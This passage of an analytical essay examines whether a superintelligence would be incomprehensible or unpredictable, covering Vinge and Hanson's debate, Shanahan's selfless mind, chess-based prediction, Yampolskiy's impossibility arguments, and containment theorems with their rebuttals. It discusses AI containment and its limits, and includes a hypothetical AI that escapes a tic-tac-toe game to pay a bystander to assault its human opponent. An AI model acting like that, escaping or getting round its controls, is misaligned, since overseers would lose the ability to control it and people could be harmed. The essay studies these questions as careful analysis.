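In 1998, Vinge reduced his view to two points. The second is the milder claim that progress could become "qualitatively less understandable" even if a million very fast but otherwise ordinary minds were doing the research. Unlike his original claim, it does not require a mind that differs from ours in kind.

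This satisfied Hanson at first. He found the new wording hard to object to and thought that timing was the main dispute left. Nine days later, after Vinge had restated his two points and said that he liked to speculate about many different scenarios, Hanson gave up on a focused discussion. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them. This is slightly unfair, because Vinge's second point is about understanding as well as change. But Vinge gave no test for when an advance is "qualitatively" less understandable. If the test is how many years an expert needs to learn it, the difference is one of degree, and Vinge would have to return to his strong claim to argue that no human could ever learn it.

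*Incomprehensible Minds*, a mailing-list message from July of the same year, describes what the strong claim would involve. Researchers already have concepts for comparing the minds of humans, animals and computers, and can use them to imagine "a zoo of possible minds", each with its own advantages. Anyone who believes in an incomprehensible, godlike intelligence has to suppose that this work would miss the concepts that matter. The message drily adds that this would explain why each generation of researchers seems to reinvent the same concepts under new names, since minds like ours could not understand the important ones.

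### A mind without a self

Few writers have tried to describe in detail how a mind could be better than ours in kind. One who has is the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012). Satori is the Zen Buddhist term for awakening. Shanahan considers only machines that nobody could build by making human-level machines faster, larger or more numerous. He argues that human thought has one built-in limit, a deep division between the subject who experiences and the objects of experience, and he asks what a mind without that division would be like.

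Shanahan arrives at the limit in stages. Infants and many animals do not distinguish how things seem from how they are. Older children do, so they can test a guess and find it wrong. But anyone who can do this can also wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything is an illusion. Such doubt leaves only the present thought and an "I" who thinks it. Once this "I" is set apart from the world, questions arise that no observation can settle, such as how a mind relates to a brain, or whether I would survive if someone copied my mind into a computer. Philosophers who hold that human minds suffer from cognitive closure would say that we lack the concepts to answer them, but Shanahan blames a habit of thought. Drawing on Wittgenstein and Buddhist texts, he describes a "post-reflective" condition, in which someone has struggled seriously with these questions and no longer thinks they have answers.

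Humans seldom if ever reach this condition, Shanahan thinks, because our brains evolved to keep one body and its offspring alive, and they treat the self as inviolable. A machine need not have that history. Shanahan adapts a thought experiment of the philosopher John Campbell, in which an intelligent creature keeps splitting like an amoeba and merging with others of its kind, and each successor inherits what was in its predecessors' minds. He makes the splits and mergers rare enough to leave time for a train of thought. These creatures could do science, and they could doubt everything as Descartes did. But "I think, therefore I am" would mean little to them, and they would more naturally conclude that there is thought. Software could live like this more easily than animals, because memories are easier to copy, split and join in digital form.

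This seems to be a difference in kind, since no amount of extra speed would produce it. Perhaps no human could think as such a mind does, but a human has described from the outside how it would differ, and a reader with an ordinary sense of self can follow the whole description. The mind might even be easier to predict than a person in one respect. Shanahan sees no reason to expect it to want to reproduce or improve itself, and if it did not, the intelligence explosion would stop with it.

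It is also unclear that this mind would be superior in the sense that worried Vinge. Getting rid of the self would not obviously make a mind better at chemistry, and Shanahan accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence might be able to do it. He thinks it would be rash to say that no human ever could, though evidence that anyone has done so is scarce and hard to verify. He also suggests that a mind could become strictly superior to ours only by passing through this condition, but that depends on a series of conjectures about what creative thought requires. Shanahan does not claim to be making predictions, and he warns that we may lack the concepts to comprehend all the alternatives.

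### The gap between chimpanzee and human

We have no description of a superior mind, so the best evidence that it could differ from ours in kind is that such a difference already arose between apes and humans. Whether another could arise depends on what that difference consists of. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with stems. The young learn these habits from their elders, and neighbouring groups have different ones. Some captive chimpanzees have learned a hundred signs or more, which they use mainly to ask for things, but few researchers believe that any of them mastered grammar.

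Human language lets people combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of sentences, many of them about things that are absent, past or imaginary. Humans also have cumulative culture, meaning they improve on what their elders taught them and pass on the improvements. Chimpanzees show at most faint traces of either.

Much of what impresses us about the gap comes from this accumulation. Shanahan points out that there is little evidence that the genetic blueprint of our brains has changed since the Upper Palaeolithic began about 50,000 years ago. Since then, people with essentially the same brains have developed agriculture, conquered numerous diseases and sent robots to Mars. Anyone who compares a chimpanzee with a modern engineer credits one brain with the work of some two thousand generations. It would be fairer to compare the chimpanzee with a band of hunters who had spears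 and fire. The gap would then look much smaller, and most of it would lie in the capacity to talk and teach.

This weakens the analogy, because talking and teaching are how one mind makes itself understood to another. Mark Twain could have learned about television by taking a course in electronics, but nobody can explain it to a chimpanzee. To put us in the chimpanzee's place, a superior mind would need an ability as far beyond language as language is beyond a chimpanzee's calls. It would also have to be unable to put the results into words for us, even slowly and in simplified form. The closest candidate is Vinge's suggestion that such minds will share and merge parts of themselves instead of describing their thoughts. That would be a much faster way to pass on knowledge, but Vinge gives no argument that the thoughts themselves would be impossible to describe.

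The LessWrong user DragonGod argues that no second gap of this sort lies ahead, because humans are already universal learners and there is no higher level to reach. This is a version of the universality thesis, the claim that humans can in principle understand anything that can be explained. One commenter replied that a chimpanzee looking at an ant, shortly before humans arrived, could have made the same argument. Another asked which features of slightly better language would have let anyone predict that its users would take over the world.

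These replies show that we might not notice a second threshold from below. That is a good reason not to rule one out, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The chimpanzee reply is also odd, because a chimpanzee could not have made the argument or any other. Crossing the first threshold gave us, among other things, the ability to argue about what lies above us, but that doesn't mean there are no more thresholds.

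A third commenter argued that humans built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were clever enough to do so, which suggests that we are near the minimum intelligence for the task. The commenter compared us to the first dinosaurs with primitive wings, which used them only to jump a little further, while their descendants can soar for hours. This is a plausible reason to think that much greater intelligence is possible. But it might be more of the same ability, as an albatross is better at flying than its ancestors were. The only known jump to a different kind of intelligence is our own, and we cannot infer from one case how often such jumps occur or whether another is possible. People who say that we would be like chimpanzees to a superintelligence are assuming a second gap of this kind, which nobody has yet shown to exist.

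A difference in degree can still leave people completely baffled. One commenter imagines a medieval lord facing a technologist making gunpowder. The lord has no idea what is going on, though his brain is as good as the technologist's. Someone could have taught him the recipe in an afternoon, but until they did, he could defend his castle no better than if he were incapable of understanding it.

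## Whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one

A weaker mind may be able to predict what a stronger one will achieve without predicting how. Suppose a medieval lord watches a gunpowder maker at work without knowing what the powder is for. He can't say what the man will do next. But if he learns that a rival has hired the man to take his castle, and that the man took four others that summer, he has good reason to expect to lose his own. How much anyone could foresee about a superintelligence depends largely on how far this kind of prediction extends.

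### The argument from chess

Supporters of the strong event horizon thesis compare a superintelligence to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, argues that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot foresee its exact moves without a machine's help.

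The argument works for chess because a player only needs to know the right move. In other activities, someone who can predict what an expert will do may still be unable to perform as well. A spectator might know exactly where a racing driver will brake and still crash the same car. The argument therefore covers only decisions that a person could carry out once they knew them, but that includes much of what people worry about, such as choosing investments or planning a campaign.

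### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a general version of the argument. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He then argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
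2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false.

The word "accurately" in the first line has to mean that the person gets every decision right. A chess player who foresees nine out of ten of a champion's moves will miss about four in a forty-move game, and one bad mistake is enough to lose. If her misses are independent, her chance of foreseeing every move is about 1.5%. She can predict this well and still be much the weaker player, so there is no contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than guesswork and claims only that its accuracy is limited. His proof doesn't establish whether the limit is nine in ten or 999 in a thousand.

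The second line of the proof holds only if the prediction arrives in time. Someone who needed a century to work out what the machine would do this afternoon could not make the same decisions in its place. If the machine's mind is merely faster than ours, the proof rules out only predictions that come early enough to use.

The third line holds only if the person works out the decisions by his own reasoning. A pupil who copies the best student's paper hands in the same answers without being as clever. Similarly, a novice could predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it, and a superintelligence might announce its plans.

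The fourth line is true by definition, but Bostrom's definition covers only "virtually all" domains of interest. People can match a superintelligence in any domain where they already do as well as possible, such as tic-tac-toe, where it could not beat an attentive child.

With these repairs, the proof shows that nobody can predict every decision of a better decision-maker in time to act on the prediction. This is a modest result, and the difficulty isn't unique to superior minds, since a grandmaster can't predict which blunder a beginner will make either. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. There are exceptions, such as a chess position with only one way to avoid checkmate, where a champion's next move is easier to guess than a beginner's.

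### Confidence about the result

A superior player is distinctive because observers can predict the result without being able to predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) notes that when he tries to guess a move by Kasparov, or by a weaker player he calls Mr. G, he can only look for the best move he can find himself. He would therefore make the same prediction for both men. He concludes that believing Kasparov is the better player means expecting the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives this state of mind its name and describes how, as a program gets more intelligent, we become less confident that we can predict its exact actions and more confident of their final outcome.

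Chess ratings let us put numbers on the difference. If a player's rating is D points below her opponent's, her expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings, E is 50%. At a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 10, so E is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points, E is 1/101, or about 1%, which she could earn by drawing two games in a hundred and losing the rest. At 1,200 points, she can expect about one point from a thousand games.

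If a chess player can narrow each of her opponent's moves to four equally likely candidates, her chance of foreseeing all forty moves the opponent makes in a game is one in 4^40, or roughly one in a trillion trillion. Yet if the opponent is rated 800 points higher, someone who bets on the opponent will win at least 98 times in a hundred.

A forecaster's confidence that a champion will win comes from what he knows about the process that chooses the moves, not from being unable to guess them. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, a short explainer, compares the champion with a player who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. Each of that player's moves is just as hard to guess, but the game could go either way.

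To predict the outcome, a weaker mind first needs to know how strong the other mind is. A chess rating summarises a player's record, and a new kind of mind attempting something for the first time has no record. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win and could be nearly certain that it would beat them, but not that it would beat Kasparov. According to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, the match ended 3.5 to 2.5, which is the score the rating formula would give for a gap of just under 60 points.

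Superior ability makes an outcome more predictable only if the forecaster also knows what the stronger mind wants. If a grandmaster is playing his small daughter and wants her to win, anyone who predicts the result from the rating gap will be wrong. His skill makes it even more certain that she will win without noticing anything odd.

### Options nobody thought to list

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though he thinks we can still make AI safer. His conclusion doesn't follow from his proof, because we can know that every action available to a machine is harmless without knowing which one it will choose. For example, we can't reliably predict a strong chess program's next move, but we know that it will be legal and that any legal move is harmless.

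This reassurance depends on having a complete list of the options. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses "cognitive uncontainability" to mean that an AI can do things we didn't think of, because we cannot effectively imagine or search its options in some domain. We may not have a complete list even for a game played on a computer. In a hypothetical example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an AI playing tic-tac-toe against a human turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human in the face.

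A forecaster who knows every move a machine could make can assign each one a probability, such as 40% or 10%. If his list may be incomplete, he must also reserve some probability for moves he hasn't imagined, and he can't take specific precautions against those. This is worse than ordinary Vingean uncertainty, because the machine may use a move he didn't list, and his precautions against the listed ones may not stop it.

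Uncontainability also has a strong form, in which the agent knows facts we don't and can use them in strategies we would not recognise in advance as successful. Arbital's example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He might well think of bringing in cool water. But if he saw the blueprint for a modern air conditioner, he would have no reason to think it would work, because he doesn't know how compressing and expanding a gas can move heat. Once the machine was running, though, he would feel the cold air.

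*Strong uncontainability* gives general arguments on both sides, which Yampolskiy quotes. One argument for expecting strong uncontainability is that some domains are rich and partly unknown. Human psychology is complicated, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it, so a mind that talks to people may have options that nobody has identified. Another argument is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would do, and we have no special reason to think that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

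On the other hand, people understand some domains very well. Even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The absence of visible aliens is also weak evidence that no possible mind could find a way to travel faster than light, since such travel would make it harder to explain why nobody has arrived.

The historical argument gives good reason to expect surprises, but they would come from missing knowledge, as the medieval lord's did. It does not show that surprises will occur in every domain, because uncontainability depends on the domain as well as the agent. A superintelligence confined to the rules of tic-tac-toe, for example, could not surprise us.

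### Predicting a mind from its goals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways to predict something about a mind far beyond ours. The first is through its design. If the builders succeed in giving it a goal that it keeps, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and greater intelligence will make it better at doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly suggest that we may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent "by inspecting its design". But we have to know that the builders succeeded. If they gave the machine a different goal from the one they intended, our forecast will be wrong, and the more capable the machine is, the larger the error will be.

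People might also be able to predict a machine that copies a particular human brain. If it kept that person's motives, friends and biographers would know a fair amount about its goals. But Bostrom warns that either the copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives.

The third route is through instrumental reasons, since agents with very different final goals would want some of the same means. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If we found superconducting cables in it, we could guess that they were there to carry electricity efficiently. This route requires less knowledge than the other two because we don't need to know the final goal, but it also tells us less, since we would learn that the aliens wanted electricity but not what they wanted it for. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might discover important instrumental reasons that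 we are unaware of, which would make its behavior harder to predict.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people predict one another. We treat someone as a rational agent, work out what he ought to believe given his situation and what he ought to want, and expect him to do what best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett applies the same method to chess computers. In principle, someone could predict a computer's move by tracing the currents in its circuits or following its program step by step, but the practical way is to ask what a good player would do.

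Against a stronger player, this method works only as far as the forecaster can see which moves are rational. He will predict an obvious recapture but miss a deep sacrifice. With a superintelligence, he would also have to estimate what it believes, and he is likely to underestimate how much it has inferred from what it has seen. Watching it would not be enough to learn its goals, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2017 that behaviour alone does not determine both what an agent wants and how rational it is. Without further assumptions, someone who watches a player lose cannot tell whether she played badly or was trying to lose.

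### Economics, selection and physics

Some forecasts can be made with little or no knowledge of what a particular mind wants. In July 1998, Dan Clemmensen wrote to the mailing list that it was impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, as long as the laws of physics allowed it. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) called this clearly false if taken literally. Another participant agreed with Clemmensen that a forecast about 2098 made in 1998 would be essentially no better than one made in 1898. Hanson answered that a forecaster can do better without safely excluding anything, because someone who gives 2% to what actually happens has done better than someone who gives it 1%.

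Hanson also thought that insight grows bit by bit, with no sudden point beyond which people know nothing, and that the best experts in banking already know things relevant to banking after the singularity. Clemmensen (1998) guessed that banking would be irrelevant to a single superintelligence. This is a fair reply, since expertise in a subject remains useful only if the subject still exists.

When Clemmensen and the other participant asked for an actual prediction, Hanson offered his paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). It models colonists who send out "seeds" from star to star. If colonists at the leading edge could keep up with it while also growing in number, some of them could grow a little more slowly and travel a little faster, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. The edge stabilizes only when nobody can do this, at which point, on average, only one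 of the seeds launched from each star survives to settle another.

This reasoning leads to some quite detailed predictions. If the risk per light year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, then a seed twice as good at penetrating dust faces the equivalent of half the distance, and one in a million survives. Doubling its hardness again raises this to one in a thousand. A thousand of the hardest seeds would therefore produce as many survivors as a trillion plain ones, so Hanson expects colonists to devote a great deal of resources to hardness, regardless of what they think about during the trip.

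Hanson needs to know a lot about the first colonists' situation, though not what they want. He assumes that their values vary, that colonies are free to act on those values, that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to dominate. Clemmensen objected that selection needs a population with replication and mutation, while the only superintelligence that matters to us is the one our own singularity produces, and it will control its own motives. Hanson replied that cultures also have a lot of control over their motives, by choosing what to teach the young, yet selection has had a big effect on which cultures we now see. He also asked how a single entity could manage complexity without having parts that might vary.

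The objection about a single superintelligence is stronger than Hanson allowed at the time. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he accepts that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Selection could have much less effect on a mind that controlled all its copies. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises another problem. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. If ships can travel very long distances in one trip, there are few generations, and different strategies might prevail.

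Bostrom's contribution to the September debate, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, also covers the case of a single superintelligence. If several independent agents compete, Bostrom expects economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. If people succeed in passing on their values to the machines, he expects the world to settle into whatever arrangement contains as much as possible of what those people value. The forecaster then has a fairly short list of futures to consider, one for each value that influential people might plausibly hold. Bostrom admits, though, that it might be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would, for example, maximise pleasure.

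He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics limits the speed, but the machine would expand only if it had a use for more matter and energy. A mind that wanted to prove one theorem and then stop might never expand.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, and proposed starting with what physical law excludes. If relativity is right, no machine will signal faster than light, whatever its goals or intelligence. We can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982, researchers used facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Such predictions are very secure, but we can't use them to determine whether a superintelligence would leave humans alone.

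Vinge replied that he had once suggested, perhaps through a character, that any goal humans can state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He granted that Nielsen had given good counterexamples. The suggestion is odd coming from Vinge, who proposed the event horizon thesis, because it is a case of Vingean uncertainty, a forecast of results without any knowledge of the means. Vinge also thought that if the transition was slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". Bostrom had pointed out that if nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, there would be no reason to try to make it go well.

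### Trusting a smarter successor

Like its human makers, a machine that designs a smarter machine has to decide whether to switch its successor on, and by the argument from chess it cannot foresee everything the successor will do. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, the designer must approve the design "without knowing the other agent's exact future actions". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. They studied it because a machine that improves itself many times would have to get it right at every step.

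A hospital board appointing a surgeon cannot list the operations she will perform or the choices she will make in each, but it can check that she is competent and wants her patients to recover. MIRI's researchers wanted a much stricter version of this check. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal, and that is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. Without knowing what the successor will do, the agent can reason that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore serve the goal.

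The logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove the general claim that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons within such a system therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same system will prove only true statements. It can trust a successor with a weaker system, but that successor could trust only one with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this, but considered none fully satisfactory.

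The difficulty arises even though the agent knows exactly what its successor is meant to do. Humans judging a superintelligence would usually know less, but they don't insist on proof. For example, a hospital board that appoints a surgeon accepts a small risk of being wrong, and it can dismiss her if her patients do badly.

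## What the theorems about computation prove

Most of the arguments so far that a superior mind would be beyond us rest on comparisons with dogs, chess champions or people from earlier centuries. Some computer scientists have tried to replace these with mathematics. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people use "impossible" both for what someone has proved impossible from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants proofs, and the theory of computation has produced proofs of impossibility since the 1930s. Nobody disputes the theorems, but it is much less clear that they are about superior minds.

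### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. A finite list of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on that symbol and its current state. As far as anyone knows, some Turing machine can carry out any computation that a computer can. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine.

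Some computations finish and others run for ever. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose a program tries one combination of numbers after another and stops if it finds an exception. In 1990, nobody could prove whether this program would ever stop. Running it for a year without finding an exception would not have settled the question, because it might have stopped the next day. Andrew Wiles's proof a few years later showed that it never will.

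The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no single method can do this in every case. Suppose there were such a method, written as a program called Tester. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Tester to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. Contrary then does the opposite, running for ever if Tester's answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". If Contrary is given its own text, Tester's answer about it will be wrong either way, so no version of Tester can be right about every program.

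In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything else people might want to know about a program's behaviour. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no general method can determine which ones have it. Gumbau Mezquita explains in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) that the theorem covers what a program does, not how it is built. For example, anyone can find out whether a machine has more than a hundred states by counting them.

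### A test for harm

The best-known application to superintelligence comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They treat a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as its input and acts on the world. Containing it requires a test that determines whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans, and a control that blocks the program if it will and lets it run if it won't. They prove that no such test exists:

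1. Suppose the test gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T with an input I, and isolate it so that it cannot affect the outside world.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms humans.
4. HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T stops.
5. Applying the test to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops.
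6. This would work for any T and I, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is valid, but it has nothing to do with intelligence. HaltHarm is only two lines of code, and a schoolchild could understand both completely and still be unable to say whether the program will hurt anyone. In terms of the four senses, the theorem is about predicting one feature of a program's behaviour, or checking the program before it runs. It doesn't show that anything is hard to explain or grasp. It also applies to every mind that works by computation, so a superintelligence could not write the test either, and the theorem does not describe a gap between a weaker mind and a stronger one.

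Alfonseca and colleagues bring superintelligence into the argument through a separate assumption, that such a machine must be able to run any program, so containing it would require a test for all programs. But many word processors would also meet this condition if they had unlimited memory, because they can run small programs called macros. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary macro will delete the user's files. People meet the condition too. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. A babysitter could in principle work through a program in her notebook and resolve to hurt the child if the program ever stopped. Parents have no general test for whether such a babysitter would hurt the child, and they have never needed one.

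Alfonseca and colleagues accept that we use billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and that our confidence in them is justified for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a machine might be able to do, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

### One program or all of them

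Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within two months in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Their main objection is that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, while engineers want to know about the particular program they are going to run. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, Wiles's work settled whether the Fermat program halts without solving the halting problem.

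Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers can prove programs correct in restricted cases such as train scheduling, but they argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted like this, because it would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the whole world as its input. Yet some programs written in such a language are entirely predictable, such as CSER's example of one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER sees no reason why an AI that surpasses humans at every ordinary task would have to run arbitrary programs. It would presumably run programs chosen because they were likely to finish and be useful. CSER does not claim that this would make such a system easy to predict in practice.

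Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", Turing machines that start with a blank tape and write as many symbols as possible for their number of states before stopping. The five-state champion writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When the paper was published, about forty five-state machines were still unresolved, and nobody knew whether one of them might stop and beat the record. They argue that if we can't predict what machines this small will do, predicting a superintelligence would be harder still. But the example also shows that a program can be very hard to predict without being intelligent. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state cases and proved that the record can't be beaten, although no general method exists for machines of every size.

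*Superintelligence cannot be contained* also defines containment more strictly than its title suggests. The control has to block every harmful program and let every harmless one run. If it were allowed to block some harmless programs too, it could keep out every harmful one by refusing anything that nobody had proved safe. At the extreme, it could block everything, which would be safe but useless. So the theorem rules out only a control that blocks all harmful programs without ever blocking a harmless one. Whether a useful superintelligence could get past a more cautious control is an important open question, but one for engineering. The 2016 preprint called containment as such impossible in principle, while the published version claims this only of "total containment".

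Rice's theorem implies that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary finished AI has a desired property. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend building systems from parts and operations already proved to have that property. Their simplest design adds a judge to a system that always finishes running. The judge checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so every output is certain to satisfy the judge. This guarantee is only as good as the definition of harm that somebody writes into the judge. It is easy to write a judge that stops a chess program from making illegal moves, but one that recognises every sentence that might lead a reader to do something disastrous would need much of the understanding that people fear they would lack.

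### What changes when memory is finite

Turing's proof also assumes an endless tape, which no real machine has. A computer with ten bits of memory can be in only 1,024 states. If it receives no outside input and is still running after 1,024 steps, it has been in some state twice. Because its next step depends only on its state, it will then repeat the same loop forever. We can therefore solve the halting problem for this computer by running it for 1,024 steps.

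In practice, this helps only with tiny machines. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would itself take a still bigger one to check. They nonetheless want AI systems to be guaranteed to finish. A standard neural network without loops always finishes because it performs a fixed number of operations. Running it repeatedly as part of an agent removes that guarantee, but stopping the agent after a set number of steps restores it.

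Gumbau Mezquita argues that limiting the question to finite machines does not avoid the problem. He accepts that we can always check one fixed, finite system in principle, but shows that this can be "PSPACE-hard" in the worst case. Most computer scientists expect the work needed for such problems to grow exponentially with their size. He then uses a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no method can certify a safety property across all finite systems at once. He thinks we would need such a method because a machine that rewrites itself might become any finite system.

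He also applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting itself. For a broad class of ways in which programs might modify themselves, no method can determine for every program whether its next modification will preserve a given safety property. He concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour. That doesn't follow, because this theorem too is about all programs, and we can still prove things about particular ones. For example, a chess program might rewrite its strategy every night but be unable to change the part that rejects illegal moves. We could prove today that it will never make an illegal move, however much its strategy changes. Gumbau Mezquita might answer that a machine with a part it cannot rewrite is not fully general, but by that standard humans aren't either, since they cannot rewrite their own brain stems.

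His worst-case result matters more in practice. If the only way to check a system is to examine all its states, nobody will finish checking a large one, even if it is possible in principle. But systems that people design to be checked are rarely the worst case.

### Yampolskiy's argument from classes of machines

Computer scientists rank abstract machines by the patterns they can recognise. Finite automata rank lowest, with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Machines with more memory recognise patterns that finite automata can't. Unlike the halting problem, this ranking does at least compare weaker machines with stronger ones. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to argue that people could not fully understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. He suggests that we would compare with a superintelligence roughly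 as a finite automaton compares with a more powerful machine.

The standard example is a finite automaton with three states that has to determine whether every opening bracket in a line has a matching closing one. A line can begin with one, two, three or four opening brackets, but the automaton has only three states, so at least two of these four counts must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are two and four. If two closing brackets follow, the automaton should accept the line that began with two opening brackets and reject the one that began with four. But it was in the same state when the closing brackets started, so it must treat both lines alike and get one of them wrong. The same reasoning shows that no automaton with n states, whatever its rules, can reliably check lines with up to n + 1 opening brackets.

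This looks like a model of incomprehension, because the automaton cannot do the task beyond a certain size, however much time it has. A person counting in her head will also lose track if the line is long enough. But with paper she can check lines with thousands of brackets, by making a mark for each opening bracket and crossing one out for each closing bracket. She needs little paper if she writes the count as a number instead, since twenty binary digits are enough to count past a million.

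A person with as much paper as she needs can do whatever a Turing machine can, although much more slowly. Without the paper, she is a finite automaton, and so is every computer anyone will ever build. Either way, humans and machines belong to the same class and differ in how much memory they have and how fast they use it. Yampolskiy partly concedes this. He says that people and superintelligences would not be in the same class "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are", and that a machine able to remember a trillion items would only appear to have infinite memory to people who can hold about seven. His argument therefore rests on a difference in capacity rather than on the theorem. As with a mind that is merely faster than ours, the limit is practical and depends on how long the explanation is and whether anyone can shorten it.

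Yampolskiy has a separate argument that many explanations cannot be shortened. He requires explanations to be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same code. The same holds at every length. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the whole system that produced them. His example is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. A bank that mentions only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that also contributed to the decision.

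But an explanation can be accurate without being complete. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan had she earned £3,000 more a year, that may be true, and she can understand it without seeing any of the model's weights. The counting argument shows that some strings are incompressible, but not that the reasons behind a good decision are among them. Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind cannot fully understand one with more possible states than its own, which assumes that understanding something means holding a copy of it. A pocket calculator can multiply nearly 10²⁴ pairs of twelve-digit numbers. No one could hold all the answers in mind, but a child who knows long multiplication can see why any of them is right.

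Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If we treat decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs, some correct decisions will have no explanation. But if no proof exists in the system, a superintelligence using that system doesn't have one either. It must have made the decision for some other reason, such as evidence or a rule of thumb, and it could tell us that reason. Yampolskiy admits that translating decisions into conjectures might not preserve what the decisions are about.

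These arguments are about explaining and understanding, while Alfonseca and colleagues wrote about predicting and checking. Even if the arguments succeeded, we could still check a great deal. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a chess machine that justifies giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A patient amateur can check the variations even if she couldn't find such a move herself.

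### A computability argument against superintelligence

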